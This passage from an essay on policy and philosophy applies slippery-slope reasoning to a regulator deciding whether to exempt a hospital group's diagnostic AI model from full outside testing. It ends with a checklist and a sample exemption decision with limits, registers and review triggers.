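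*Having someone other than the beneficiary decide* can weaken every link in the slippery slope, because the whole series of exemptions is more likely if one lax person decides each step. NASA's booster manager could lift his own launch constraints. By contrast, Article 46 of the EU AI Act requires an authority to tell the European Commission and the other member states about each exemption. They have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have the exemption withdrawn. But if nobody objects in time, the exemption counts as justified, even if a ministry was too busy to read the notice.

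*A public register* lets opponents count the small steps between A1 and A2. The FAA keeps a searchable database of its exemptions, but applicants can also use it to copy whatever worked before. When deciding whether to ask for public comments, the FAA considers whether a request would set a precedent and whether it is identical to earlier ones (*14 CFR 11.87*, 2000). The first exemption of a given kind can therefore get more scrutiny than the fiftieth. The US agency that regulates alcohol and tobacco publishes almost none of its exemptions, for reasons of tax confidentiality. This prevents applicants from copying them, but also prevents outsiders from counting them.

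*A statement that the decision sets no precedent* is meant to break the link from A0 to A1. Rizzo and Whitman note that before the seventeenth century, English courts of chancery decided cases for the particular people involved, so an exception created no claim for anyone else. Modern attempts have been less successful. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the US Supreme Court said its reasoning was "limited to the present circumstances", but in 2011 a federal appeals court relied on that reasoning in a dispute over ballots in Ohio.

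The theologian Paul Ramsey, whom Rizzo and Whitman quote, explains why such statements tend to fail. The features that justify an exception can also be present in another case. A regulator that gives good reasons for exempting the hospital group and then says those reasons don't count next time is being either unfair or insincere. It would also be going against official advice. In *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), ACUS, a federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, asks them to treat similar applicants alike and to explain individual exemptions in writing. The official would do better to say exactly whom the decision will help.

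Whoever can grant an exemption can often drop its limits too. Rizzo and Whitman suggest making the limits harder to change than an ordinary decision. Americans can't raise or lower the voting age of 18 a month at a time, for example, because changing it would require a constitutional amendment. The regulator's board could require seven of its nine votes to raise a cap. Even then, people who can't change a limit may try to reinterpret it, so the regulator should define limits with numbers and lists rather than adjectives.

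### When to change the rule instead

Nielson thinks exemptions should be rare. When an agency keeps granting similar ones, he takes that as a sign that the rule is wrong and that the agency should consider changing it for everyone. ACUS gives the same advice. The FAA eventually changed its rules for drones in this way, and European Union legislators did the same for machinery, more hastily and with less evidence, in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

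One reason is fairness, because a large company with lawyers can get an exemption more easily than a small one, which may not know that it can ask. The alcohol and tobacco agency told Nielson that larger manufacturers apply more often, though it suspected that small ones need fewer exceptions. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, whom Nielson cites, worries that agencies may write overly broad rules if they can always grant waivers, and that companies then depend on keeping officials' goodwill.

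The regulator should base the amendment on the rule's purpose. Rizzo and Whitman discuss the famous example of a ban on vehicles in a park. Someone who thinks only about the word "vehicle" might ban wheelchairs, a mistake they would avoid by remembering that the ban protects pedestrians from traffic. The testing rule is about what models can do, so a good amendment might give models with a fixed list of outputs a short test instead of the full one. The mine safety agency told Nielson that it gets few petitions partly because many of its standards specify results and let the mine choose the method.

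But a rule's purpose can be vaguer than the rule itself. The threshold is crude, but developers can't get a model under it by arguing. "Models that pose no serious risk need no test" would state the purpose well, but every developer could argue that its model poses no serious risk.

One application rarely justifies amending the rule, because the regulator would have to guess which other models belong in the exempt class. Writing an exception into the rule also goes straight to A1. The official could instead set a trigger, such as five similar exemptions in a year, at which the board must review the rule. If most applicants complain about the queue, the review should start with the number of testers.

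### Two objections to using slope arguments at all

LaFollette thinks we should avoid slippery-slope arguments in moral and political debate, even though some of them are sound, because people mostly use them to defend the status quo. One of his examples is an American preacher who warned in 1846 that freeing enslaved people might lead to black governors, legislators and judges. The preacher was right about where emancipation would lead, but wrong to think the result would be bad. Another is Thomas Taylor, who in 1792 mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for women's rights by arguing that it would lead to rights for animals. LaFollette quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who called this kind of argument "the trump card of the traditionalist", since it works against any reform, however good.

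The colleague should take that last point seriously and explain what is wrong with A2, as well as how the regulator might reach it. But it isn't obvious which side in the hospital case is defending the status quo. The testing rule was a reform, and developers could have opposed it by warning that tests would lead to licences and licences to bans. The hospital group can also make a slope argument about where refusals would lead. The regulator can correct for the bias LaFollette describes by asking both sides for the same evidence.

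LaFollette also argues that the slope argument adds nothing once we have evidence. Bob's counsellor is right because she knows what happened each time he tried to have just one drink. Without that record her advice would be far too cautious, since most people who drink don't become alcoholics. But a regulator facing its first application has no record of its own. It can write out the links in the argument to work out which evidence to look for elsewhere, a modest use LaFollette could probably accept.

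His point about omissions is a good one, because people form habits by not acting as well as by acting. An official who has refused ten hospitals may stop reading the eleventh application properly. Her colleague, who worries about the habit of granting exemptions, ought to worry about that too.

The other objection, from the philosopher David Enoch's *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, is that people who are bad at telling cases apart will also misjudge slippery-slope arguments. Enoch intends this as a slippery-slope argument itself, so anyone who accepts such arguments has to address it.

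According to *Slippery Slope Arguments*, an exchange on the website of the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, Enoch thinks people would do better overall to give up slope arguments than to keep using both good and bad ones. Abraham replies that we can weigh the likely damage from a slope against the damage from holding back, so we don't have to choose between always and never using these arguments.

Enoch would presumably say that we do this weighing badly. Sometimes we do, but his argument has to pass the same tests as the colleague's. He needs to show that using a good slope argument makes us noticeably more likely to accept a bad one later, and that the bad ones do more harm than the good ones prevent. Giving up all slope arguments would also mean ignoring real slopes. If the official is worried about her own judgement, she can limit slope arguments much as she would an exemption, by considering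 only those whose proponents name the steps, give evidence for the weakest step and say what would happen after a refusal.

### A checklist and a draft decision

The official can put the following questions to any request. The answers here are for the hospital group.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How do we know the model is harmless? | We don't yet. A short check could confirm that it returns only names from a fixed list of diseases. |
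| What does waiting cost? | The group must give the length of the queue and the number of patients affected. |
| Can it get the benefit without an exemption? | Partly. It can already use the model in its own wards, but other hospitals can't. |
| Which later case do we fear? | A2, where research models go out untested. A3 and A4 would need new reasons. |
| Which link would an exemption strengthen most? | A0 to A1, because a similar scan reader could ask for equal treatment. |
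| What is likely if we refuse? | Other hospitals apply anyway, and some lobby for a carve-out. |
| Does the expected loss outweigh the benefit? | Probably not with narrow wording, but it does if A4 is bad enough. |
| Can we reverse the decision? | Yes, if the model stays on the group's own servers. |
| How many others could give the same reasons? | A few makers of scan readers, so an amendment can wait. |

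The answers favour an exemption with limits, provided the testers can do the short check. If they can't, the colleague is right and the regulator should refuse. Otherwise the decision might read:

1. The hospital group may supply its diagnostic model to other hospitals before the full outside test is complete.
2. We grant this for two reasons together: patients in those hospitals are waiting for diagnoses now, and the model returns only names from a fixed list of diseases. Neither reason would have been enough alone.
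3. The exemption takes effect only if the outside testers first confirm that users cannot obtain any other kind of output.
4. The group must keep the model on its own servers, record every use and report any unexpected output within a day.
5. The full test must begin within 60 days. The exemption ends when the testers report, or after six months if that is sooner. Officials who took no part in this decision will consider any request for more time, and the group must prove its case again.
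6. Two board members who did not handle the request have approved this decision, and either may suspend it.
7. No more than five exemptions on these grounds may be in force at once. Raising that number takes seven votes of the board. If we grant five within a year, the board will review the rule.
8. We will publish this decision in a public register, along with later exemptions and refusals.
9. Any applicant who meets both grounds and accepts the same conditions may rely on this decision. Nobody may rely on it because a product is medical, because research may save lives in future or because customers are trustworthy. Six months without an incident will not count as evidence about any other kind of model.
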